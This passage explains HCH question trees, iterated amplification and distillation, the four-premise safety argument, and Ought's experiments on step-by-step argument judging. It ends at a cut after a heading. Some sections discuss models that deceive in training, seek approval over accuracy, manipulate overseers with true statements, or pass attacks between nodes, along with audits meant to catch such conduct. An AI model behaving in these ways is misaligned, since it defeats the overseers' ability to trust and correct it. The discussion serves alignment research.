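# Humans, imitations or assistant models at the nodes of HCH-style question trees

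## HCH and the three kinds of base case

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure for answering questions. A person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates that same person with the same help. Each imitated person can therefore consult another imitation, so a hard question can spread over a very large tree of copies of one human. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to try to do what people want), named the procedure in 2016 in *Humans consulting HCH*. Eliezer Yudkowsky came up with the recursive acronym.

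Researchers use HCH as a target for training. Nobody can build it, because no machine imitates a person perfectly. Ajeya Cotra describes the problem it is meant to address in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). A model that narrowly copies human behaviour is comparatively safe but can do little that the human cannot. Training a model with rewards for results lets it find methods no human would think of, including some that no human would want. A large tree of copies might avoid both problems, because it could do far more than one person while each step was still done by a copy of someone its designers trust. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise model so far of "a human's enlightened judgment", though still a problematic one.

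Any program that approximates HCH needs something in place of the copies of the person. This can be a real person, a model that predicts what a particular person would answer, or a general-purpose assistant model of the kind companies sell as chatbots and agents. In programming, a "base case" is the point at which a recursive procedure returns an answer without calling itself again. A question tree can have a human, imitation or assistant base case, depending on who or what answers at that point.

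### How the recursion stops

Write H(Q, J) for the answer that a person H gives to a question Q, after some fixed amount of time, with a question-answering machine J within reach. HCH is a machine J for which

J(Q) = H(Q, J) for every question Q.

The machine gives exactly the answer that the person would give with the machine's help. Christiano used the same equation in *Implementing our considered judgment*, before he had the name HCH. In that version, the person gets a few days for each question, may write programs, run experiments or ask a friend, and stores the question and the answer as computer files of at most a gigabyte each. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such machine, J, exists, provided that it may choose its answers partly at random.

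The equation does not require H to do any work. Suppose H hands every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer. Then H(Q, J) is J(Q), the equation reads J(Q) = J(Q), and every machine satisfies it, including one that prints nonsense. Partial loops cause the same problem. Christiano gives the example of a chess player who analyses positions without noticing that the game can return to an earlier one. The loop can then take any value, although the correct value is a draw. He also considered a more harmful solution, an answer V that makes whoever reads it respond with V to the question at hand. A machine that always returned V would satisfy the equation. Christiano thought such an extreme case unlikely, partly because a person can answer some questions without the machine.

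The recursion ends at questions easy enough for the person to answer directly. The person splits harder questions into smaller ones. In chess, "Does White win from here?" becomes one question for each legal move, and a position that is already checkmate needs no further questions. As long as every sub-question is smaller than its parent, by some measure that cannot keep decreasing forever, every branch ends and the answers at the bottom determine all the answers above them.

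A node is one step of work, which consists of receiving a question, possibly asking sub-questions, and returning an answer. A leaf is a node with no sub-questions. In HCH, the same person answers questions at the leaves and splits questions and combines answers at the other nodes. A node is a leaf only because that person judges its question easy enough to answer directly.

### A tree with thirteen nodes

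Marta runs a town library, and the council has asked her whether the library should open on Sundays. She splits the question into three parts, and each part splits into three more.

| Marta's sub-questions | Questions at the leaves |
|---|---|
| Would enough people come? | How many people visit on a Saturday? How many of them would merely switch to Sunday? What happened in nearby towns that tried it? |
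| Can the library afford it? | What would the extra shift cost in wages? What would heating and cleaning add? What could the library give up to pay for it? |
| Would it be fair to the staff? | Who would have to work the shift? What pay or time off would make up for it? May the library oblige someone who objects? |

The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 nodes. Nine are leaves, and the other four ask questions and combine the answers. Only answers travel back up, so the Marta at the top sees three short replies but not the wage figures or visitor counts behind them. Each question also has to make sense on its own. A node that has not been told about the library or Sundays cannot answer "Who would have to work the shift?" *Recursive amplification*, by Ought, a non-profit that worked on splitting up reasoning tasks, includes code for such trees, and its first exercise is to fix this problem by passing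 the parent questions down.

In Marta's tree, a node exchanges messages only with the node above it and the nodes below it. Alex Zhu calls this weak HCH in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018). In strong HCH, the copies can also write to one another and to a shared memory, so the node that looks for savings could read the wage estimate from the node beside it. Zhu says most people mean the weak version by "HCH", while Christiano had come to mean the strong one. The small tree is enough to show what changes when someone or something else does Marta's work.

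### What each kind of leaf has to do

With Marta at every node, the tree consists of thirteen sittings. In the ideal case, she begins each one in the same state, with no memory of the other twelve, and reads one question. At a leaf, she says what she thinks. She knows the building and the staff, and she can go and check the door counter. The last question in the table is whether the library may oblige someone who objects. She can't look that up, so she has to decide, and the tree was built to collect her decision.

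An imitation of Marta at the same leaf is instead supposed to produce what Marta would have written. Suppose the counter recorded 240 visits last Saturday, but Marta, relying on memory, would have written 180. The imitation's correct output is then 180, and answering 240 would be an error. On the question about the unwilling colleague, the correct output is her verdict, including any bias or kindness that influenced it. A model's accuracy depends on what its training data revealed about Marta, and a thousand of her estimates about heating bills may reveal little about her views on compulsion.

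An assistant model at the leaf has to give a good answer, regardless of who else would give it. If it can read the counter log, it should return 240, doing better than both Marta and her imitation. Without the log, it may return a plausible figure for a library of that size or request data. Its answer to the question about compulsion is harder to judge. The model might summarise employment law and recommend asking for volunteers. That could be sensible advice, but it comes from training that a company designed for millions of users. The training didn't aim for agreement with Marta, so nobody checked the advice against her views.

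So a leaf can be accurate by one standard and wrong by another. In HCH, the person's answer is itself the standard. An imitation's error can be measured against that standard by asking Marta the same question and comparing the answers. This comparison is a poor measure of an assistant's error, since some of the difference from Marta's answer is improvement. Most people would want the improvement on the visitor count, but it is much less clear what would count as an improvement on the question of fairness.

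### Replacing the leaves or the whole tree

A designer who wants to save Marta's time might give the nine leaves to a model and keep her at the other four nodes. She would still choose the questions and see the leaves' answers, so if one of them put Saturday visits at 24,000, she could reject it or rephrase the question. If the model takes over all thirteen nodes, it also decides which questions are worth asking. If it split the council's question into attendance, cost and opening hours, it would leave out fairness to the staff at the first step, and even good answers from the leaves would not correct that omission.

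Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, locate the human contribution in this upper part of the tree. They have no outside measure of a good answer to a complicated question. Instead, a person implicitly defines a good answer by deciding how to combine the answers to the sub-questions, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. Marta might decide that a small unfairness outweighs a large attendance, or the reverse, and she makes that decision at the top node, not at a leaf. So a tree with models only at the leaves keeps this part of HCH, which a tree made entirely of models loses, even if both trees use the same model at the leaves.

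The arrangement can also be reversed, so that a model splits the question and combines the answers while Marta answers nine small questions. This tree literally has a human base case. Every fact and preference in it comes from her, but she doesn't choose which ones the model requests.

Programs with one model at every node are now common. Ought's *Amplification* describes agents that make subcalls to copies of themselves, which requires no human. In Ought's code, a depth setting ends the recursion by falling by one at each level until, at depth 0, the language model answers without sub-questions. At depth 2, with three sub-questions each time, the program would produce a tree of the same shape as Marta's. This counter replaces the person's decision in HCH about whether a question is easy enough to answer now. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), the model at each node makes that decision,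 since it is trained in when to delegate, how to word the sub-tasks and how to combine the results. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) and *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describe related designs in which a model calls itself on new prompts and, in the later work, "a single set of weights drives every node".

### Amplification and distillation

Even with models at the nodes, running a full tree for each question takes a lot of computation. With ten sub-questions per node and ten levels, one question requires more than 1.1 billion nodes. Christiano proposed training a model, in small steps, to give the tree's answer without running the tree.

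The first half of each step is amplification. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for a human H who answers a question with access to a model M. In practice, H calls on several copies of M. Cotra's example is a personal assistant who has one copy sort out the team's meeting times, another the client's lunch and a third the client's budget, then combines the results. The second half is distillation, which trains a new model to give directly the answers that the amplified system gives slowly. The new model then replaces M, and the two halves repeat.

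Marta's tree can grow through repeated rounds of distillation. At the start M is untrained and its answers are useless, so Marta ignores them and Amp(M) is just Marta. The first distillation produces a model M₁ that imitates her unaided answers, a tree of one node. In the second round Marta puts three sub-questions to copies of M₁ and combines the replies, and M₂ learns to imitate this four-node tree. In the third round she consults three copies of M₂, each standing for a tree of four nodes, so the full tree has 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 nodes. A model M₃ that learned this round perfectly would directly give the same answer to the council's question as the thirteen-node tree. After n rounds the model stands in for (3ⁿ − 1)/2 copies of Marta, which is 29,524 after ten rounds, while Marta herself asks at most three questions and combines three answers in each round.

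The human expert would have to do this for very many training questions, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model, the human predictor H', on her recorded steps and used it to produce the training data.

The trained model need not contain anything like a tree. Christiano and colleagues hope for a model that "approximates" an exponentially large team of copies of H, but they treat splitting questions as a temporary aid to training, and the finished model may reach its answers quite differently. They also expect the human to do less of the work as the model improves, until the model might even find the useful sub-questions. A project can therefore start with models only at the leaves and gradually move to models at every node without anyone having chosen that.

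If the imitation were perfect in every round, the process would settle at a model that further amplification doesn't change, M = Amp(M). This is the equation for HCH with M in place of J. Hubinger says that getting there requires unlimited training data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time, so no real run does.

### Predicting one step or predicting the whole tree

Christiano defined buildable versions of HCH for systems that do stop short. Given a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Other versions replace prediction with a reinforcement learner that maximises the human's rating of its output, or with a betting market on what the human will say.

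HCHᴾ and P's prediction of HCH are different systems. To train HCHᴾ, a developer gives Marta a question and access to the current system, waits for her answer, and corrects P if it predicted something else. A developer can run that experiment today, but training P to predict HCH itself would require the ideal tree's answers, and no one can run the ideal tree. In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano makes a similar point about the reinforcement-learning version. Nobody can give feedback on the ratings HCH would assign, so conventional methods cannot train a system to maximise them.

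HCHᴾ is trainable, but P's own errors affect the target it learns to predict. Suppose P tends to leave holiday pay out of wage estimates. Marta consults HCHᴾ about the Sunday shift, gets a figure that is too low, and tells the council that the library can afford to open. P then correctly predicts that Marta would say this. It gets a perfect score on that question even though the answer is wrong, because the mistake came from the help she received. A direct prediction of HCH would aim at what Marta would say with flawless help, and the predictor's own errors would not change that target. In HCHᴾ they do, at every level where someone consults the system.

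Christiano did not claim that the buildable versions would keep the ideal's attractive properties. They cannot be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside them, and he did not know whether they would be as capable. He was also unsure whether they would keep reflecting the human's judgment. A person who declines to act on answers that look odd gets less out of the system, but is more likely to get something in line with their interests.

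### Where the human comes in

A human can be involved in the tree in three ways. Marta may read questions while the tree runs, on the day the council asks. She may have only answered practice questions during training last year, so that a model now runs alone, using what it learned from her. Or she may be only part of the definition of the target, if developers aim for the answers she would give but never ask her anything.

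Real proposals often mix these. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, whenever the system has something to answer, there is a 1% chance that the person answers a training question. The other 99% of the time, the system uses its prediction alone. If each of the thirteen nodes had a 1% chance of involving Marta, she would take part in about one tree in eight. In Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an autonomous system consults its overseer with a probability of perhaps 0.001% per decision and otherwise does what it predicts the overseer would have told it to do. At that rate, Marta would see one question in about 7,700 trees. Hubinger similarly allows the model to take H's place in Amp(M) during training, either for a fixed share of the time or more often when it is confident. He regards this as effectively the same procedure.

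Christiano gives two reasons for not letting the rate fall to zero. Overseers who are never called forget how to do the job, and a predictor needs some real answers to learn from. The second reason weakens as predictors improve. A strong enough predictor might only need to be told to predict what Bob would say if somebody had trained him to oversee it. Bob would then be part of the definition but would never be consulted. Without any consultations, though, nobody could find out that the prediction was wrong.

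HCH has a person at the top and a machine at every node below, so putting a model at a node does not in itself depart from HCH. People can describe HCH as a tree of humans because the machine is assumed to imitate the person perfectly. If Marta is the person at the top, an imitation of her departs from HCH to the extent that it fails to match her. An assistant model is not meant to match her, so it is a different kind of node from the one HCH specifies, even when it gives a better answer.

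Christiano's own programme, however, moved away from having a human at each node. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu writes that people should picture HCH with a corrigible assistant at each node, and he reports that Christiano had no major disagreement with the document. "Corrigible" here means well-intentioned and extremely cautious about whether one is in fact helping. Zhu's assistant starts out as a deliberately limited question-answerer and is trained to go back to its overseer whenever it is unsure what the overseer would approve of. At the leaf about the unwilling colleague, such an assistant would send the question back to Marta.

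## The safety argument for HCH, premise by premise

Sending a hard question back to Marta helps only if the designers have good reason to rely on her judgement. The safety argument for HCH starts from one reliable person, extends that reliance to a very large tree of copies, and then extends it again to a trained model that stands in for the tree. Christiano, Cotra and Hubinger each supplied parts of the argument. Assembled, it has four premises:

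- The trust premise is that each node means well and is careful.
- The composition premise is that a tree of trustworthy nodes is itself trustworthy.
- The target premise is that HCH itself best meets the training objective, so developers know what training aims at.
- The approximation premise is that where the trained system falls short of HCH, its errors are harmless mistakes and not harmful aims.

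The trust and composition premises together imply that HCH is trustworthy. The target premise connects HCH to training, and the approximation premise addresses the difference between HCH and the model that training produces.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* presents much of this as an induction that starts with a well-intentioned person. If amplification preserves alignment, the person working with several copies of a model is aligned too. If distillation also preserves alignment, so is the new model that learns from them, and the next round can begin. Cotra says both conditions seem necessary but are probably not sufficient. A failure in any round matters because each round's model helps train the next.

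### What the premises take from human nodes

In *Universality and security amplification* (2018), Christiano writes that if many copies of himself worked on a problem together, he would expect each to make an honest effort and to help the group notice its mistakes. He can expect this because he knows himself. Designers who choose Marta can likewise look at her past decisions, give her instructions, and ask her why she did something. The choice of person matters because Christiano's hopes in *Humans consulting HCH* are conditional on the human being "suitably prudent and wise".

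The composition premise is more plausible because the copies are all the same person. Many problems in organisations arise because members have different interests and so claim credit or protect their departments. Thirteen copies of Marta have little reason to do either. Designers can also give every node the same rules. Hubinger hopes that all of the ideal tree's optimisation power will come from its humans, because it consists only of humans whose conduct the designers can control. Optimisation power is the capacity to search many possibilities for one that scores well by some standard, and the danger is a search that uses a standard nobody chose.

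Marta's answer doesn't depend on the model's output, which helps the target premise. Developers can ask her a question, give her the helpers, and record what she writes. The approximation premise draws on a vaguer idea. According to Cotra's summary, imitation lowers the risk of misalignment, without removing it, by keeping a system within the range of known human behaviour. A near miss would then resemble something a person might have written, but it might not preserve the person's good intentions.

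### A loss function with a known optimum

A loss function is the score that training is meant to minimize. Hubinger distinguishes outer alignment, which is about whether we would like a model that really pursued this objective, from inner alignment, which is about whether training produces a model that pursues it at all. The target premise belongs to outer alignment, and the approximation premise belongs mostly to inner alignment.

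Hubinger gives outer alignment a precise form. Let X be the set of possible inputs and A the set of possible outputs. A model M is a function from X to A, and 𝓜 is the set of all such functions. A loss function L gives each model a real number, and the lowest number it gives to any model is

l* = min L(M), taken over all M in 𝓜.

L is "outer aligned at optimum" if every model M* for which L(M*) = l* is at least trying to do what we want.

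The definition covers every optimal model, so a loss function fails if a helpful model and a hostile one tie for the lowest score. The word "trying" means that honest mistakes don't count against a model, because Hubinger wants to call HCH aligned even if it misjudges a heating bill.

One objection is that no loss function could meet this definition. For any optimal model, there could be another that gives identical answers but also breaks into the computer's operating system while it runs. If the loss depends only on the answers, both models are optimal. Hubinger replies by counting every channel through which a model can affect anything as part of its output. This answers the objection, but an imitation loss would then have to compare side effects as well as text.

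A model's behavior at the lowest possible loss matters because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of users' reported satisfaction, which may be a good proxy for long-term benefit to society until a system learns to earn high ratings by manipulating the users. No real training run reaches the lowest possible loss, but better training brings a system closer to whatever the loss function rewards most, so it is somewhat reassuring if that behavior is acceptable. Hubinger thinks the reassurance is only partial, because a model on the way to the optimum can still pursue a crude substitute for the goal, or behave well in training in order to deceive.

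Hubinger sees a strong case that imitative amplification meets the definition. His example scheme trains M to minimise the difference between its output and that of a human who consults M. The loss reaches zero when M = Amp(M), the equation for HCH. If no other machine satisfies that equation, the optimum is HCH, and "HCH is just a bunch of humans after all". He thinks there is a strong case that a group of humans with sensible instructions is aligned. He adds that the training data must keep growing for this to work, because a finite set of questions doesn't determine how the model behaves on others.

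HCH is "known" only in the sense that developers know what it consists of, not what it would answer. They could check a thirteen-node tree by having Marta answer thirteen times, but nobody can check a billion-node tree that way. Hubinger argues that researchers can at least reason about humans and how they interact. The safety argument therefore still depends mostly on the trust and composition premises, and Hubinger's case for the target premise largely assumes that HCH itself is aligned.

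### Approval in place of imitation

Developers can use the same tree with a different objective. In approval-based amplification, they train the model to produce the output that a human with the model's help would approve of most.

Suppose Marta, with help, would estimate that a Sunday shift costs 480 euros. Under the imitation objective, 480 is the best answer. Under the approval objective, Marta reads the model's answer and rates it. She might give a bare "480" seven out of ten, but give nine to an answer of 430 with a reassuring breakdown. Training would then push the model towards the reassuring breakdown.

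Hubinger argues that the optimum of this scheme is a tree of humans interspersed with models, rather than whatever answer HCH would approve of most. Marta consults helpers while she rates, and the same training has taught those helpers, and the helpers below them, to seek approval. The models at every level therefore choose what to say by how much approval it will win. People already often win approval without deserving it, and Hubinger concludes that such a tree is not safe.

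Marta could write her own answer first and then rate how close the model came, which in theory turns approval back into imitation. Hubinger is sceptical because Marta still sees the model's answer before rating it, and it may change how she thinks about the comparison. He has a similar worry about debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Nobody knows what perfect play in such a game looks like, and some false claims may be easier to defend than true ones.

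In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano's intuition was that the reinforcement-learning version of HCH, which is trained on approval, could probably be as capable as the learner inside it, while the imitation version, which is built on prediction, probably could not match its predictor. His wider programme also relied on approval. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu explains that imitation mainly gets each new model started and that most of the alignment guarantee comes from reinforcement learning with audits. An amplified overseer, stronger than the model, questions it at length about its reasons for randomly chosen actions and penalises it heavily for anything subversive. Zhu admits that nothing guarantees the model's explanations match its actual reasoning, but he expects honesty to be the easiest way for it to pass the audits.

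So a defender of the approval version cannot use the target premise as Hubinger states it, and has to argue that the audits work. The imitative version can have this problem too. A person inside HCH could ask her copies to search every possible reply for the one she would rate highest. The optimum of training would still be HCH, but HCH would contain a search for approval. Whether this happens depends on what the people in the tree choose to do.

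### Where the goal comes from

Cotra compares Christiano's scheme with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, which also alternates amplification and distillation. A network suggests moves, a slow search through possible continuations improves on them (amplification), and the network learns to predict what the search will choose (distillation). In Go, however, the rules determine who wins, so a bad habit loses games and training can correct it.

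Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between their method and programs of this family is that theirs has no such external objective. No rules like those of Go settle whether the library should open on Sundays. Only Marta's way of splitting the question and combining the replies settles it, which is why they say a human must be involved. They want the model to learn the goal while it learns to be competent, and they reject the alternative of writing down a reward first and then training a capable agent to maximise it.

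The trust premise also has to hold at the combining nodes, because value judgments enter there. Even with nine perfect answers at the leaves, a different person at the top could reverse the decision.

### Bad days and bad arguments

Even a well-chosen person sometimes fails. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If he spent a day at each node in a tree of 1.1 billion nodes, he would feel that urge at about 1,100 of them.

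He thinks reliability amplification can probably fix chance failures of this kind. It combines several agents that are probably well behaved into a group more reliable than any of them. If three Martas answer each question independently and the majority decides, the group fails only when at least two of them fail on the same question. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, that happens about three times in a trillion.

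Voting among ten copies of Marta doesn't protect against a clever argument that would persuade her every time she read it, because all ten would make the same mistake. Christiano calls such an input an attack. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) describes how an attack could spread. The attack might be a misleading piece of philosophy or a form of blackmail, and it might arrive with the original question. Once a node succumbs, it can try to pass the attack on to other nodes. A bigger tree has more nodes where an attack could start.

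Christiano's answer is to keep each node's input too simple to contain an attack. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest input that would corrupt one person, and k⁰ the complexity of the questions too simple to split further. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, a group can break a dangerous question into pieces, each safe for the member who reads it. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a person, and groups made of groups would be even harder to corrupt.

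To define complexity, he imagines drawing questions at random by a mixture of harmless strategies. If µ(Q) is the chance of drawing the question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Half the time, the procedure draws some other question and picks one of its N sub-questions. A sub-question Q′ that could come from many parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on therefore has

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Q′ is sure to be simpler than its parent if no one parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of that sum. In other words, nobody should be able to guess the parent from the sub-question. With 16 sub-questions, each one has to drop about five bits of information about its parent. Marta has three sub-questions, so each of hers has to drop only about 2.6 bits. "What would the extra shift cost in wages?" easily meets this condition, since any shop or clinic might ask it. But passing the parent questions down, as Ought's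 exercise does to make sub-questions understandable, undoes this. A node that can read the whole chain above it can also read an attack hidden there. Christiano was sure that his definition was not the right one, and he hoped for a better one.

He also proposed a test in which ten people would work full time, each writing a query every thirty seconds, to produce about two million queries a year. He suspected that a modest effort to look for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random drawing, so the year's work would be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack on a careful overseer, felt unsafe assuming this for 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between attacks would appear. Saunders notes that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word phrases, and that 10³⁰ corresponds to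 phrases of roughly seven words.

This protection greatly limits what the person can do. Someone who sees only a few words at a time cannot translate a French sentence by reading it. Christiano accepts that after enough rounds the overseer may know no French and have to recommend a dictionary. Saunders notes that if the inputs form a small enough fixed set, designers could record Marta's response to each one in a table and use the table in her place. People would have to work out explicit methods of reasoning for the AI to learn, so he thinks it inaccurate to say that such a system learns to reason from humans.

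The defence protects the trust premise but removes part of what made it plausible, because Marta can never use her feel for a whole situation. Saunders also considers an overseer who may read anything and has between fifteen minutes and a day to do so. She would apply her common sense at every step. Developers could try some version of this now, but Saunders does not expect the approach to stay secure as the tree grows.

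### From trustworthy nodes to a trustworthy tree

Human society, like HCH, is made up of humans, and it often does things that no intelligent member would choose. The same could happen in a tree where the human at every node means well.

Agents in the tree can achieve a sub-goal without serving the purpose behind it. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, one group of agents proposes raising the number of views, and another group, which knows nothing about revenue, competently raises the number by counting every view three times. A node deep in the tree might also ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. Nodes higher up pass on whatever strikes them as important, so in a large enough tree, the messages that reach the top may be selected for how readily nodes pass them on, whether or not they are true.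 Hubinger calls this memetic selection and says the design has to exclude it.

Christiano also worries about a harmless-looking way to split a question. A node asks what the user wants, gets back a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour is best according to that description. If Marta's copies did this and the description left out fairness to the staff, the best plan might be a rota that no librarian could tolerate. None of the copies would have meant any harm, but together they would have optimised for a faulty description, without the caution that Marta herself would have shown.

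Christiano thinks that reliability and security amplification could probably deal with the competing messages, since both methods apply to groups as well as to individuals, though he says the tools for analysing this are missing. The harmless-looking split is harder to avoid, because the person at the node must not only be sensible but also understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. He was hopeful mainly because he expected researchers to make progress on that theory. Having copies of one person doesn't help much here either. A shared aim removes the motive to mislead, but a node still has to guess which details the node above will need.

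Hubinger would address such worries by instructing the people in the tree. In an extreme case, each person could carry out one tiny operation, like a transistor, so that together they ran a program none of them understood. Designers can forbid this, and Hubinger thinks that with the right prohibitions, HCH would probably be aligned.

But prohibitions can make almost any tree safe. If every person may answer only simple arithmetic questions, the tree is aligned and nearly useless. So the claim that HCH is aligned means little unless it specifies a level of ability. Hubinger accepts this point and restates his view as the claim that an HCH made of actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. That is weaker than what the composition premise seems to imply, and it leaves open whether any one set of instructions makes the tree both safe and useful.

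### Whether "aligned" keeps its meaning

Stuart Armstrong doubted that there was a stable property for the induction to preserve. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), he pointed out that most systems are aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. Armstrong agreed that some process could probably ensure that if one model is aligned on a set of tasks using a set of policies, the next model is aligned on the same tasks using the same policies. But the method gives the next model harder tasks and more policies to choose from, and that guarantee doesn't cover them.

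A node with a small task may also lack the context to do it well. In Armstrong's example, an AI driver on the way to an important meeting must decide whether to run over a pigeon, and it matters whether the bird is a common pigeon or the last male passenger pigeon. Sending every node the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing up the work.

Armstrong is more worried about the person at the top. In late rounds she depends on powerful models to summarise the evidence and predict what each policy would do, and they can steer her using only true statements. She also may not be able to rely on her other selves. Armstrong imagines being the human in an early round and distrusting what the humans in later rounds, perhaps himself, will do with far stronger helpers. He might use his own helpers to manipulate them, believing this was right. That weakens the assumption that copies of one person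 have no reason to work against each other.

Wei Dai replies that Armstrong's criticism overlooks corrigibility. The models are meant to try to help the user and keep the user in control, and this attitude is supposed to survive each round and correct itself. Christiano made a similar reply to an earlier version of Armstrong's argument. He said that he could try his best to help an alien get what it wanted without knowing what that was, so "trying to help" can keep its meaning as a system's tasks change. Dai also cautions that a religious fanatic who put personal values ahead of the user's control would be the wrong person to start from, and that corrigibility might not be easier to learn than values, as hoped.

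Zhu's FAQ reports two intuitions behind Christiano's optimism: corrigibility has a simple core that people should find easy to teach, and a somewhat corrigible system will want to become more so. If that is right, the induction gets safer as it proceeds. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes that a system slides towards corrigibility by itself. It argues that in the original version of the idea, everything else about the system improves, because engineers can still correct it. Zhu says that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility proved fragile.

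Corrigibility is a better answer to Armstrong's complaint about definitions than to his complaint about summaries. Even a model that sincerely tries to help Marta has to choose which facts to show her, and the choice may change what she wants. Zhu grants that a system could accidentally lead its user to drastic conclusions, and calls this a potentially severe problem. He does not think it rules out the approach, since a very clever human assistant could do the same.

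### What a different node would have to supply

If the node is a model, the trust premise needs other evidence, because a model doesn't have Marta's years at the library. For an imitation, designers would have to show that it reproduces her caution on strange questions as well as her usual answers on familiar ones. For an assistant, they would have to show good intentions and caution directly, because it doesn't imitate a particular person. In both cases, the evidence would have to cover splitting and combining questions. Designers would also have to restart the search for attacks, since the inputs that mislead a model may differ from those that mislead Marta.

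The composition premise would require nodes to obey prohibitions, recognise dangerous kinds of optimisation, and notice when an answer from a lower node has gone wrong. Voting would help only to the extent that copies of the model fail independently.

To meet the target premise, an imitation needs a real person's answers as its target. The person must have the same help as the imitation and must answer at the combining nodes as well as the leaves. An assistant has no such person to imitate, so its developers would have to say what behavior would score best on its training objective and why that behavior is desirable.

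Supporting the approximation premise would require reason to think that a model's departures from HCH are mistakes of fact or skill. Hubinger proposes that a human with access to an earlier version of the model regularly inspect the current one for deception. If models did all the inspecting, someone would have to show that they could detect deception and would report it. An assistant's developers never meant it to match HCH, so they would also first need another standard for telling shortfalls from improvements.

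## Experiments with human judgments at the nodes

In several experiments, groups of people did the work at the nodes of question trees or parts of them. Their judgments were good enough to train models on and to measure models against. But the trees did not reliably produce right answers, and they were slow when people did all the work.

None of these experiments tested HCH itself, because they used pools of volunteers or paid workers and HCH needs the same carefully chosen person at every node. The results are therefore mostly evidence about composition, and about competence more than good intentions. They show how often people who each see a small part of a problem together get the whole problem right.

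### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), Ought tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they could call true or false with at least 90% confidence. The expert then argued for the claim step by step, whether it was true or false, and a second expert picked quotations from the review to rebut each step. The judges, who did not see the review, each read one step and gave a probability that its claim was true.

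Every argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw short quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the argument relied on subclaims, so some judges decided whether quotations supported a subclaim while others decided whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps, and at least four people judged each step.

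A step passed if a chosen percentile of these judgments exceeded a chosen threshold. For example, if four judges answered 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that were true) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
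| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that were right) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The perfect precision at depth 0 comes from accepting only two claims. At depth 2, the judges accepted eleven claims, of which ten were true, and turned down fourteen other true ones. Rejecting every claim unread would have given an accuracy of about 51%. (The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees instead of 49, which makes little difference.)

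After seeing the data, Ought chose separate settings for each depth to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. The table therefore shows the best results these judgments could yield on these trees, and results on new trees would probably be worse. Other settings gave much weaker results at depth 2. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55. The results also don't establish that depth 2 beats depth 1, even though some depth-2 judges had more text to read.

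The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, in practice the most doubtful judge, so a single sceptic could veto a step. This casts doubt on the idea of making nodes reliable by majority vote. Ought's judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average judgment was above 50% even when the claim was false, and a majority vote would preserve that bias.

### Why the judges disagreed and erred

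People who read the same step often gave very different probabilities. Ought took this as a sign that the task was not clear enough and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Thirteen copies of Marta would presumably disagree less, but their agreement would make a shared error harder to notice.

Ought studied the mistakes using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, at which nine false claims passed. In eight of them, judges didn't notice that some key evidence was missing, and in eight the individual steps were too complex. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually cared about the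 film's artistic treatment of history. The rebuttal couldn't point out the gap because it had to consist of quotations, and no quotation states that evidence is absent.

Missing context caused a related problem. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review, then many such cases had

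P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who saw only q could reasonably believe S. The facts that refuted it were scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could be only about 200 characters long. This is a simple failure of composition, because the tree could reach the wrong verdict without anyone at the nodes being careless or ill-intentioned.

Twelve true claims failed at the same setting. Errors by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of these failures, and in six the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. For example, a reviewer may spend a whole paragraph making a film sound good without saying so in any one sentence. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and were told to choose claims suited to depth-2 trees, so the results may not carry over to claims from elsewhere.

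### When people also split the questions

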